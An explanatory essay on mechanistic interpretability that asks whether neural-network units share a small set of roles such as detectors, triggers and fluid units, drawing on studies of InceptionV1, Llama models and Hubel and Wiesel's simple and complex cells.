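# Do Neural Networks Have a Small Set of Functional Roles? Detection, Gating and Context Mixing across Layers and Architectures

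## What it means for part of a network to have a role

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that chains together a very large number of simple calculations. Training on examples sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and nobody decides in advance what any one part of the network will do. Yet researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of trained networks, keep finding parts that seem to have a job, such as detecting a pattern, switching a signal on or off, or collecting information from elsewhere in the input. Some researchers suspect that the same short list of jobs accounts for the parts at every depth and in every network.

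Llama-3.1-8B is a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. After the words "Finally, some NGOs", its most probable next word is "are". In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) switched off nine neurons spread over the first seven layers, and the most probable next word became "leaders", at 53%, as though the text had read "some NGO". This suggests that the nine neurons together detect the plural ending -s. It is harder to tell whether "detector" names a general kind of job that parts of quite different networks also have. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and a label that fits nine of them may not fit many others.

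### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The list starts as a code for the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial code and everything earlier layers have added.

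The first half of a layer contains attention heads. For each position, a head gives a weight to that position and each earlier one, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. This carries information from one token to another. Heads differ in which tokens they weight most heavily. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe a 2019 study of a translation model in which some heads attended to the neighbouring token, others followed grammatical dependencies and others concentrated on rare words.

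The second half, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on one position at a time, and it contains the neurons. A neuron's output, its activation, is

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$'s are the numbers in the residual stream, the $w$'s are the neuron's weights, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The best-known choice for $f$, ReLU, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron is therefore active when the stream resembles the pattern in its weights and silent when it does not. (Llama models use a variant that multiplies this value by a second weighted sum of the same inputs.) The activation then scales a second set of weights, and the result goes back into the stream. So a neuron has an input side, the patterns that raise its activation, and an output side, what it adds when active. Older image models lack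 the residual stream, and there a neuron takes its inputs directly from the layer before, within a small patch of the picture.

Researchers also study parts that are not separate components of the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a learned feature, and it usually corresponds to a combination of neurons. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a combination of neurons in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active at any mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, most of the model's answers began to turn to the bridge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit among the things that researchers call features,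 and attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. "Unit" is a more neutral word for a part of any size to which someone assigns a role.

### Role and content

A neuron that responds to dogs and one that responds to commas differ in content but have the same role, because both are detectors. Neurons can also share content but differ in role. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a group of neurons that all concern dog heads. For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway suppresses the other. The neurons after that respond to heads facing either way, so the role changes from picking out one particular arrangement to accepting any of several.

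Language models show the same split. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked a Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced which neurons the answer depended on. Some had to do with Texas, and the team labelled others "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The "say a capital" neurons affected what kind of answer the model gave. Adjusting the strongest one was enough to flip the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions. An automatic labelling tool had described this neuron by its input, as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The neuron would therefore count as a detector if sorted by what activates it, but as a unit that writes the output if sorted by its effect.

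Existing catalogues often mix role and content. Shilov and colleagues sort their neuron groups into eight classes, of which "grammar" and "topic" are subject matters, but "token suppression", which means lowering one particular word's probability, is an operation. This mixing is harmless in a catalogue of behaviours but would distort a count of roles, because a group that promotes football vocabulary and a group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an" might well have the same role.

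### Switching a unit off

The standard way to test whether a unit matters is ablation, which means removing or replacing its output and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, which is less likely to push the network into a state it never otherwise reaches.

Ablation shows that a network depends on a unit, but not what the unit does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Their example is the zebra finch. Briefly silencing one song region of its brain disrupts singing at once, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region, apparently because the sudden silencing upsets circuits further along. Ablating an attention head in a network raises a similar problem, since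 later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

A unit can also have a role even if ablating it has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, one in each of six layers, that make Llama-3.1-8B favour a word starting with a vowel after "an". They kept these six, plus four neurons that are important for nearly everything, and switched off all the other neurons in those layers. The model's predictions hardly changed, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they match) of about 0.06. Also switching off all six raised it to 4.56, but switching off any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07. One of the six, kept without the other five, restored most of the effect. Each neuron would seem to do nothing if tested alone, so here it makes sense to treat the group as the unit.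 This isn't true of every group. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A better test of a part's role is to state the operation it performs, then predict which later quantities should change and which should not. The best example is still an old study of InceptionV1, in which Olah and colleagues examined neurons that respond to curves. They worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons, then set weights by hand to do the same. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

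### The choice of unit and superposition

The number of roles one finds in a network depends on the unit one analyzes. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the wrong choice of unit can make an analysis fail from the start, because single neurons reveal little if the network stores its information in directions that span many of them. Attention heads raise the same difficulty. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads into independent directions and finds one head in which separate directions handle different functions, including marking salient entities and starting a sequence, so whether that head has several roles or none depends on how one counts.

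A neuron may have more than one role because a network can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues explained this as a way to save neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and a later layer can tell the car and dog signals apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make a network harder to study. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle.

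Sparse autoencoders were the main response, and for some years most work on circuits used learned features or whole heads instead of neurons. But the same activity can be described by more than one dictionary, so a count of features by role depends partly on the dictionary used. Meanwhile, researchers have returned to neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that would account for a Llama model's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons did so almost perfectly, roughly as few as with learned features. Much of the gain came from measuring each neuron's activation directly. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, where all the neurons' contributions are already mixed, which made neuron circuits look about a hundred times larger.

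A sharper challenge came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, the company that ran the study of the plural neurons. InceptionV1 has a well-known polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and judged that nearly 90% of these "poles" had one main job. For the older GPT-2 XL, 1.7% of neurons had been interpreted in 2023, compared with about 70% of a random sample of 500 now, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

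Those two figures measure different things. The 2023 project had a language model predict each neuron's activity from a written description, a much stricter test than having one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the new standard is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The objection seems fair, but if most neurons meet even a looser standard, then it is reasonable to ask what job each of those neurons does, which it would not be under strong superposition. For now, Hu and colleagues' advice to treat the chosen unit as a hypothesis seems right.

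### Four claims in one

The idea that a network's parts have a small set of roles packs together four claims:

1. The roles are few.
2. Those few roles cover most units.
3. The same roles recur in other networks.
4. The concentration of each role, meaning the share of units that have it, follows depth (position between the first layer and the last) and abstraction (how far a representation has moved from the raw input towards general properties).

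Any of these can hold without the others. A short list of roles is easy to make. Every neuron turns inputs into an output, so the single role "transforms its input" covers them all. A list is worth having if knowing a unit's role lets us predict something we otherwise couldn't, such as what will happen when one of its inputs is removed.

The evidence is thinnest on coverage. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found, none larger than 128 neurons, account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of fresh prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. They explain no layer's contribution on the other nine prompts in ten, though undiscovered groups might. Grammar groups make up 2.9% of the groups they classified but cover 15.3% of the prompts that those groups explain, so a role that is rare among units could still account for many prompts.

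The claim about recurrence goes back to *Zoom In*, which offered three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The third, called universality, was that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether universality extended beyond a few low-level visual features. If it held in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features".

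Universality in that sense is about features and circuits, and so about content as well as role. The claim that roles recur is weaker, because two networks might both consist largely of detectors without sharing a single one. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. In roughly that situation, a list of roles would still apply but a list of features would not. But finding curve detectors in four networks is little evidence that the rest of their units divide up in the same way.

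In InceptionV1, early layers detect edges and curves, and later layers detect more abstract features such as floppy ears and wheels. But ear detectors and curve detectors are both detectors, so the mix of roles could be identical at both depths. To support the fourth claim, one has to show that the roles change with depth, not only the features detected.

### Kinds, or the ends of a scale

A list of roles that passed all these tests could still name either natural kinds or the ends of a continuous scale. Chemical elements are the standard example of natural kinds. Every atom has a whole number of protons, and that number determines many of its other properties. Tall and short are the ends of a scale, and most people fall somewhere between them.

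An archetype is an idealised extreme form of a role, and the concept makes sense whether roles are natural kinds or positions on a continuous scale. If roles are natural kinds, units should fall into clumps with few cases in between, and a unit's clump should predict properties not used to define the clump. If archetypes are only the ends of a scale, most units will lie between them. Joshua Clancy's *What's in the box* takes the second view. It derives three archetypes by pushing a few simplified measures to their extremes, and places real neurons between them.

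The share of a layer's neurons that are detectors has a definite value if roles are natural kinds, but depends on a chosen cutoff if roles lie on a scale. Two teams with different cutoffs could then report different shares for the same network. For example, six neurons favour a vowel after "an". One of them restores most of the effect alone and the others contribute unequally, so whether the model has six neurons with that role, or one neuron and five helpers, depends on the cutoff.

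## A proposal with three archetypes: detectors, triggers and fluid units

A neuron has many inputs and one output, which limits how its inputs can combine. In *What's in the box*, Clancy starts from that constraint and works out what the most extreme ways of combining inputs would look like. He then guesses what each would be good for and predicts where in a network each should appear. He posted the essay as a personal project and ran no experiments.

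### Three measurements

Clancy thinks the neuron is often the wrong unit, because one neuron can mean different things in different situations. He therefore counts any set of weights that turns inputs into an output as a unit, from a whole network down to the weights on a few of a single neuron's inputs. To find the units inside a neuron, one would record which inputs contribute each time the neuron is active on the training data, then group the inputs that tend to contribute in the same cases.

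He then asks three things about each unit. Do its inputs occur together or separately? Does each input have a weak or a strong effect on the output? Is the output active less often than the inputs, equally often, or more often? The real answers would fill a large table for every neuron, and he admits to simplifying them drastically. One can write the last comparison as a ratio,

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{out}}}{(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)/n}$$

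where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share of cases in which the output is active and $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the shares for the inputs.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has three inputs, each active in 20% of cases, and all three are active together in 5%. If they were independent, this would happen in only 0.8% of cases. Each active input adds 0.4 to the neuron's sum, and the constant $b$ is −1. Two active inputs bring the sum to −0.2, which leaves the neuron inactive, but three bring it to 0.2 and activate it. The neuron is therefore active in 5% of cases, so $r$ is 5/20, or 0.25. It is a detector because its inputs tend to occur together, each is too weak to activate it alone, and its output is rarer than any of them.

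Now suppose a neuron has four inputs, each active in a separate 2% of cases. Each adds 1 to the sum, and $b$ is −0.5, so any one of them is enough to activate the neuron. The neuron is active in 8% of cases and $r$ is 4, so it is a trigger. When inputs never overlap and each is enough on its own, $r$ always equals the number of inputs.

A fluid unit has a ratio of 1. For example, a network that controls a hand catching a ball might have inputs that track the ball's position and speed. These inputs change constantly, but the neuron's sum stays above zero, so the cut-off at zero never applies and the neuron just computes a weighted sum. One neuron's output means little by itself, but a few dozen together could convert the ball's position in the visual field into a position for the hand.

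The ratio $r$ depends on the data as well as the weights. If the constant in the three-input neuron were −0.3 instead of −1, any one input would switch it on. If the inputs overlapped only in the 5% of cases where all three are active, the neuron would then be active in half of all cases, and $r$ would be 2.5. If the constant stayed at −1 but the three inputs always occurred together, in the same 5% of cases, $r$ would be 1, the same as for a fluid unit, although the neuron would still need all three inputs. The same neuron could therefore belong to different archetypes on different bodies of text.

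### From twelve combinations to four

Two choices with two options each and one with three options make twelve combinations. Clancy rules some out as nonsensical and gives examples. Inputs that are weak and occur separately would never activate the neuron, which removes three combinations. Strong, separate inputs can't make the output rarer than the inputs, and weak inputs that occur together can't make it more frequent, which removes one combination each. Clancy keeps four of the remaining seven and treats two of those four as variants of the fluid archetype.

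| Inputs | Output rarer | Output equally frequent | Output more frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, weak | Detector | Fluid | Excluded |
| Together, strong | Not discussed | Fluid | Not discussed |
| Separate, weak | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Separate, strong | Excluded | Not discussed | Trigger |

He doesn't explain why the other three are missing. One is easy to leave out. If inputs are separate and each is enough to activate the neuron, $r$ equals the number of inputs, so it can be 1 only if there is a single input or if some inputs suppress the neuron. If a suppressing input never occurs together with an exciting one, it has nothing to suppress, and the neuron just passes a signal along.

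In a more realistic case, strong inputs occur together and make the output more frequent. Suppose ears, a snout or a tail can each switch on a dog neuron. Most photographs of dogs show at least two of these, so the inputs overlap, but the output is still more frequent than the average input. This is a trigger with backup, and it seems likely to be common.

In the last case, strong inputs occur together but the output is rarer, which looks like a veto. Suppose input A is active in 20% of cases and input B in 15%, always alongside A, and B has a large negative weight. The neuron is active only when A occurs without B, which is 5% of cases, and $r$ is about 0.29. By frequency alone, it is nearly indistinguishable from the detector above. The two differ in the sign of one weight, but Clancy says he is ignoring whether inputs excite or inhibit. A list derived this way therefore leaves out an important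 role, in which one unit controls another's signal.

Inhibition also matters for computing logical functions. Olah and colleagues reported circuits in InceptionV1 that compute AND, OR and XOR over visual features, where XOR means "one or the other but not both". A single standard neuron can't compute XOR, because one weighted sum with one threshold can't separate the cases where exactly one feature is present from the rest. A list of roles for small groups of neurons might therefore need to include XOR, even though a list for single neurons would not.

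### What counts as a strong input

Whether an input counts as weak or strong can depend on how it is tested. If a neuron needs two inputs, adding one when both are absent does nothing, so that input looks weak, but removing one when both are present eliminates the output, so it looks strong. For a neuron that needs only one of two inputs, the results are reversed. Clancy proposes a different measure, each input's average contribution, meaning its typical size times its weight.

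*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the two tests explicit and sorts connections into three types much like Clancy's. It treats a language model as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs send signals to one another. Connections form an AND gate if the receiving part affects the answer only when all its senders are present, an OR gate if any one sender is enough, and an ADDER gate if each sender adds its own share.

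To find the gates, Chen and colleagues run the model on a normal text and on a corrupted version, for example one changed just enough to make a different answer correct. In "noising", they run the normal text and replace a connection's signal with the one from the corrupted run. This picks out AND connections, where every sender is needed, but tends to miss OR connections, because the other senders cover for the lost one. "Denoising" is the reverse: they run the corrupted text and restore a normal signal. One restored sender is enough for an OR gate but useless for an AND gate. Connections that only noising finds are therefore AND, those that only denoising finds are OR, and those that both find are ADDER. (A veto would count as AND here, since the receiver needs the suppressor to stay at its normal value, which may be silence.)

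Chen and colleagues then found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that the task needs. This is some evidence that sorting connections by how their inputs combine can reveal information that wasn't used to sort them. The additive type is the least reliable, because some ADDER connections end up labelled as AND or OR if the cut-offs for the two tests don't match. Clancy's fluid units would have the same problem, since someone has to choose a tolerance for "equally often". An ADDER gate is also a weaker idea than a fluid unit, because its parts needn't depend on a group for their meaning.

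### What each archetype would be for

Clancy next guesses functions from forms and compares this to an anatomist seeing a heart for the first time and inferring that it pumps blood. He calls each function a niche.

A detector can recognise a pattern in the input or in the network's own decisions. For example, if the signals for "turn left" and "turn right" are both active, a detector for that conflict could suppress both until one is clearly stronger.

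Fluid units can compress several continuous quantities into one, expand a command into many small adjustments, or rearrange data so that later neurons can separate it more easily. For at least some tasks, a network can get from input to output using fluid units alone. Fluid units do poorly at choices where blending two actions is worse than taking either one.

Clancy gives triggers four functions. One is to ignore a difference that doesn't matter, and he predicts that the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to dog heads facing either way are triggers. Another is to group things into a class, as a fruit neuron might respond to apples or pears. A trigger can also start a behaviour that suits many situations, such as running away. He calls the last function framing. For example, once the network has recognised a face, a trigger could use that to help find a half-hidden eye.

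Knowing that a unit is a trigger therefore doesn't tell us which of four different things it does. A unit that looks like a trigger may also not be one. A polysemantic neuron that responds to cars and to cat legs has the same form as a trigger, with strong inputs that occur separately. Clancy proposes looking at the neurons that receive its signal. If they react in the same way to either group of inputs, the output has one meaning and the unit is a trigger. If some react only in the car cases, the output has two meanings. He hopes that the distinction appears in the next layer, because searching further downstream would take far more work. He suggests that complex groups of inputs are more likely to carry separate meanings, and that a neuron probably has no more than two or three meanings.

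### The signifier divide

If twenty unrelated situations activate a neuron that makes an ant run, "run" describes the neuron better than a list of those situations. An edge detector in the first layer of an image network affects the final answer through many complicated later steps, so "edge" describes it better than any account of those effects. Clancy infers that every trained network without loops has a boundary, which he calls the signifier divide, where the best description of a unit changes from one based on the input to one based on the output.

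The "say a capital" neuron in Llama would be on the output side, because its effect on the answer is easier to describe than the contexts that activate it.

Clancy argues that the divide arises because training tends to build on what is already there. If walking is useful in many situations, for example, a network will probably develop one way of walking and connect many situations to it. For the same reason, he expects triggers at the divide. He adds that successive units on the input side hold more and more information about the situation until many situations start to share one response, after which units hold less.

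That argument works for single units but not for whole layers. A later neuron can draw on more of the input than an earlier one, but each layer's state is computed from the state before it, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the original input. A test of the divide would therefore have to look at units one at a time.

The position of the divide should depend on the task. An image classifier outputs a label such as "cat", which describes the input, so the network may have almost no output side. The part of an image generator that turns random noise into a picture has almost no input side, because the noise means nothing. Between these extremes, a richer input moves the divide later in the network, and a richer output moves it earlier. Clancy expects the divide to be sharp where detectors connect directly to triggers, as in "if X, do Y", and blurry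 where fluid units carry the signal across. Since he also expects fluid units everywhere in neural networks, he doubts that the divide is ever really sharp.

### Abstraction as a compression ratio

To compare units by how abstract they are, Clancy uses a ratio:

$$A = \frac{B(X)}{B(Y)}$$

$B(Y)$ is the bandwidth of the unit's output, or how much information it can carry, and $B(X)$ is the bandwidth of the part of the network's input that the output depends on. In practice, one would trace the unit's signal back to the input and count the pieces that feed it. An edge detector that depends on 50 pixels would score 50, and a face detector that depends on 5,000 would score 5,000.

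He separates this from generality, the set of training cases in which a unit is active. Detectors raise abstraction but lose generality. If a signal active in 20% of cases passes through a chain of three detectors, each with a ratio of 0.25, the final output is active in about 0.3% of cases. A trigger that pools four such outputs, each active in separate cases, raises this to 1.25%. This is a good reason to expect networks to need both detectors and triggers.

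The measure is hard to apply to triggers. A trigger that responds to a dog's head at any angle discards the angle, and one that responds to any mammal discards the species. Clancy says the mammal unit is more abstract than its inputs but the dog-head unit isn't. The angle is irrelevant to what the dog-head unit represents, and in information theory removing noise doesn't count as compressing the message. But the two units have the same form, so the measure can't distinguish them unless one already knows what each represents. He asks whether this makes the exercise moot and leaves the question mostly open. His suggestions include averaging the count over many examples.

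Framing makes this problem worse. If recognising a face helps a network find the nose, a count for the nose unit would include everything that fed the face unit. Clancy treats the face signal as a separate message and leaves it out of the count, which again requires knowing what the signals are.

By this count, abstraction also nearly always rises with depth, whatever the neurons represent, because each neuron condenses several inputs into one output. A finding that roles change with "abstraction" might therefore show only that they change with depth.

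For outputs, Clancy instead measures abstraction by how much of the output a unit affects. A chief executive's order is abstract in this sense, and it becomes less abstract as managers turn it into specific instructions. He argues that input abstraction and output abstraction measure different messages, so it makes no sense to put them on one scale that rises and then falls.

### How the roles would grow during training

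Recognising danger and responding to it are each useless to a network without the other. For example, an ant that freezes whenever something large moves could do better by noticing that the thing is getting closer and running away, but it would gain nothing from only one of these changes. How does training, which proceeds by small improvements, produce both?

Clancy proposes that nearly all units start out fluid. Early in training, many of them learn crude, overlapping, local links between input and output. These links compete, and the units that lose stay connected and take on other roles. Some begin to use the cut-off at zero and become detectors, or gather separate inputs and become triggers. At first they only sharpen choices the fluid units already made loosely. Because the fluid units still connect input to output, recognition and response can improve together in small steps.

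He expects detectors to build up layer by layer from the input end, and triggers from the output end. The two may never connect, because if combinations of local features are enough to get the right answers, fluid units in the middle can link detectors to triggers directly, and the network memorises without finding a general rule. Even a complete chain from detectors to triggers would soon gain new fluid units, since every new detector creates relationships worth modelling, such as the distance between two eyes. Clancy thinks this is the part of his essay most likely to be wrong, but researchers can test it by saving copies of a network throughout training and measuring the same units in each.

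### Predictions without tests

Clancy's main claim about concentration is that every archetype occurs throughout a network, and only the proportions change with context. For networks that have no loops and are well trained, he predicts:

- Detectors are much more common on the input side, and their number drops sharply at the signifier divide.
- Triggers cluster early in the network, where they remove irrelevant differences, and again at the divide, where separate pathways converge on shared responses. A scattering of them lies between.
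- Fluid units occur at every depth and every level of abstraction.
- Past the divide, a neuron's effect on the output describes it better than its input does, and any detector there responds to combinations of output signals, then suppresses some or adds to them.
- Framing triggers become important in some networks, especially those with rich inputs and rich outputs.

He tested none of these. He thought the software to do so didn't exist yet, though he expected it fairly soon, and he encouraged others to try.

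The prediction that all archetypes occur at every depth is very hard to refute, because almost any network will contain some of each if the cut-offs are loose enough. The two clusters of triggers could easily fail to appear, so predicting them is a stronger test. But Clancy also uses the drop in detectors and the second cluster to locate the divide, and anyone who does so can't then count them as evidence for it. Researchers would first have to locate the divide independently, for instance by checking at each depth whether a unit's inputs or its effects describe it more accurately.

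### The older pair: simple and complex cells

Detectors and triggers have a long history in the study of vision. About sixty years ago, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified two types of neuron in the primary visual cortex of cats. A simple cell responds to an edge at a particular angle and place. Within its patch of the visual field, it responds to light in some regions and dark in others, and according to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, adding up the contributions of those regions predicts its response to a new image. A complex cell also responds best to edges at one angle, but does so across a range of positions.

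Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain this. As *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* explains, a simple cell collects signals from several cells in the relay station between eye and cortex, and the patches of those cells lie along a line. An edge along that line excites all of those cells at once, which makes the simple cell AND-like. A complex cell collects signals from simple cells that prefer the same angle at different places, which makes it OR-like.

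The scheme has held up fairly well. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* reports that recordings from pairs of cells in cats showed pools of simple cells driving complex cells directly, with no evidence of direct excitation the other way. But the simple cells in those pools fire in synchrony. That perhaps fits the trigger with overlapping inputs, which Clancy skipped, better than the trigger with separate inputs.

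*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned the scheme into an artificial network that alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. An S-cell learns a pattern. Signals that match the pattern excite it, while another cell inhibits it in proportion to the overall activity in the same patch, so strong activity of the wrong shape doesn't set it off. One parameter controls the strength of this inhibition, and raising it helps the S-cell tell similar patterns apart but makes it less tolerant of distortion. A C-cell has fixed connections and responds strongly whenever at least one of the S-cells in its area does. If the pattern moves a little, a different S-cell responds and the C-cell keeps responding.

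Fukushima knew that the biological scheme had exceptions, such as direct connections from the relay station to complex cells, and treated the scheme as the main stream of information flow. He guessed that the same pair of operations repeats in higher areas of the brain, until some cells respond only to one specific pattern wherever it appears. This was an early version of the idea that a few roles recur at every level of abstraction. But in the neocognitron the designer assigned the roles, and each layer of the pair contains only one type of cell. Clancy claims that training produces a similar division on its own, with the types mixed together.

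In 1999, Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published a model in which the OR-like units take the maximum of their inputs instead of adding them up. Taking the maximum prevents ten poor matches of strength 0.1 from outweighing a single good match of 0.9, as they would in a sum. Their model agreed with recordings from the part of the monkey brain that responds to whole objects. For Clancy's pure trigger, the sum and the maximum are the same because only one input is ever active. They differ when several inputs are active at once, and a standard artificial neuron can only add its inputs.

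None of these models gives fluid units their own layer or cell type. The closest match is the simple cell, which is a detector because it is selective, but which sums light and dark within its patch almost linearly, as a fluid unit does.

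## Feature detection: units that respond to a pattern

A detector compares its input with a pattern and responds only if the match is close enough. In a neuron, the weights set the pattern, while the constant $b$ and the cut-off at zero determine how close the match has to be.

### Direction and threshold

One can picture a neuron's $n$ weights as an arrow in a space of $n$ dimensions, and the $n$ numbers it reads as a second arrow. The weighted sum depends on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle $\theta$ between them:

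$$w \cdot x = |w|\,|x|\cos\theta$$

For inputs of a given length, the sum is largest when the input points the same way as the weights, zero when the two are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8. The inputs (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but the first points the same way as the weights and gives a sum of 5, while the second gives 4.8. Both activate the neuron if $b$ is −4, but only (3, 4) does if $b$ is −4.9, so a more negative constant makes the neuron more selective. A longer input can activate the neuron despite a poorer match, since (8, 6) points the same way as (4, 3) but gives 9.6. Transformers limit this problem by rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before it reaches the neurons.

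The constant also decides whether a neuron needs all its inputs or only one. Suppose a neuron reads two features, A and B, through weights of 1:

| A | B | Sum | Output if $b$ = −1.5 | Output if $b$ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With a bias of −1.5 the neuron computes "A and B", and with a bias of −0.5 it computes "A or B". In Clancy's scheme, the first is a detector and the second is a trigger, although their weights are identical. These labels hold only while A and B stay near 0 or 1. If A sometimes reaches 2, it can activate the neuron with the −1.5 bias without B.

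Some patterns take more than one layer to detect. A dog's head facing left has its snout on the left and its neck on the right, and a head facing right has the reverse. A neuron that adds up detections of a snout and a neck on either side, with $b = -1.5$, responds to both kinds of head, but it also responds to two snouts and no neck. Two layers avoid this mistake. In the first layer, one neuron responds only to a left snout with a right neck, and another responds only to the mirror image. A neuron in the second layer responds if either of them is active.

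### The founding case: image models

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for researchers to go through them one by one. One article in the resulting series, published in the online journal Distill, sorts all the neurons in the first five layers into "neuron groups". Many early neurons belong to families that respond to the same pattern at different angles. Curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. Another family responds to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, which often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

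The case for the curve detectors rests on seven kinds of evidence, which Olah and colleagues intended as a general toolkit for testing any feature. When they optimised an image to activate one of these neurons, curves appeared. Photographs that activated it strongly contained curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it moderately contained less perfect ones. Artificial drawings of curves also activated it, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started. The other three come from the weights: how the network builds the detectors, which later neurons use them (mostly detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces), and the handmade copy that behaved much like the original.

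The weights of a curve detector show that it responds to a conjunction of features at different positions. It takes input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a 5×5 grid of weights, and the positive weights trace out a curve. At each point along that curve, a small piece of curve at the matching angle excites the neuron, and pieces at the opposite angle suppress it. None of the tests fully excludes a second cause of activation, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, but such a cause would have to be rare or weak.

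Olah and colleagues' example of a union is the pair of pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The neurons that combine a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. The neurons that merge the two pathways also depend on the head's position. The area in which they detect a head extends in a different direction for each pathway, so that the snouts end up at the same point. The network could have recognised dogs in any pose with far fewer resources by detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues were surprised that it learned separate cases first. They call the pattern "unioning over cases" and report seeing it repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models. The evidence is weaker than for the curve detectors because they had not yet tested this explanation by editing the weights.

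Single neurons are not always the best way to explain an image network, however. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's most important neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. The components explained the network more completely, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret.

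### Pattern detectors in language models

In a language model, a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons. Leaving out a constant, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$x_{\text{out}} = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the set of weights through which neuron $i$ reads the stream and $v_i$ is what it adds when active. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this works like a memory, in which each $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern and $v_i$ is the value stored under it. Shilov and colleagues summarise their finding as neurons that detect patterns in text and promote particular vocabulary items. On this account every neuron is both a detector and an output writer.

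A feed-forward neuron reads only one position, so it can detect a phrase only if attention has already brought information about the earlier words to that position. In a 2024 study of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, Elena Voita and colleagues found many neurons that detect single tokens or n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. They also found dead neurons, which never activate, and positional neurons, which respond to a token's position rather than its identity. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes other feature detectors, including neurons for sentiment, French text and Base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters.

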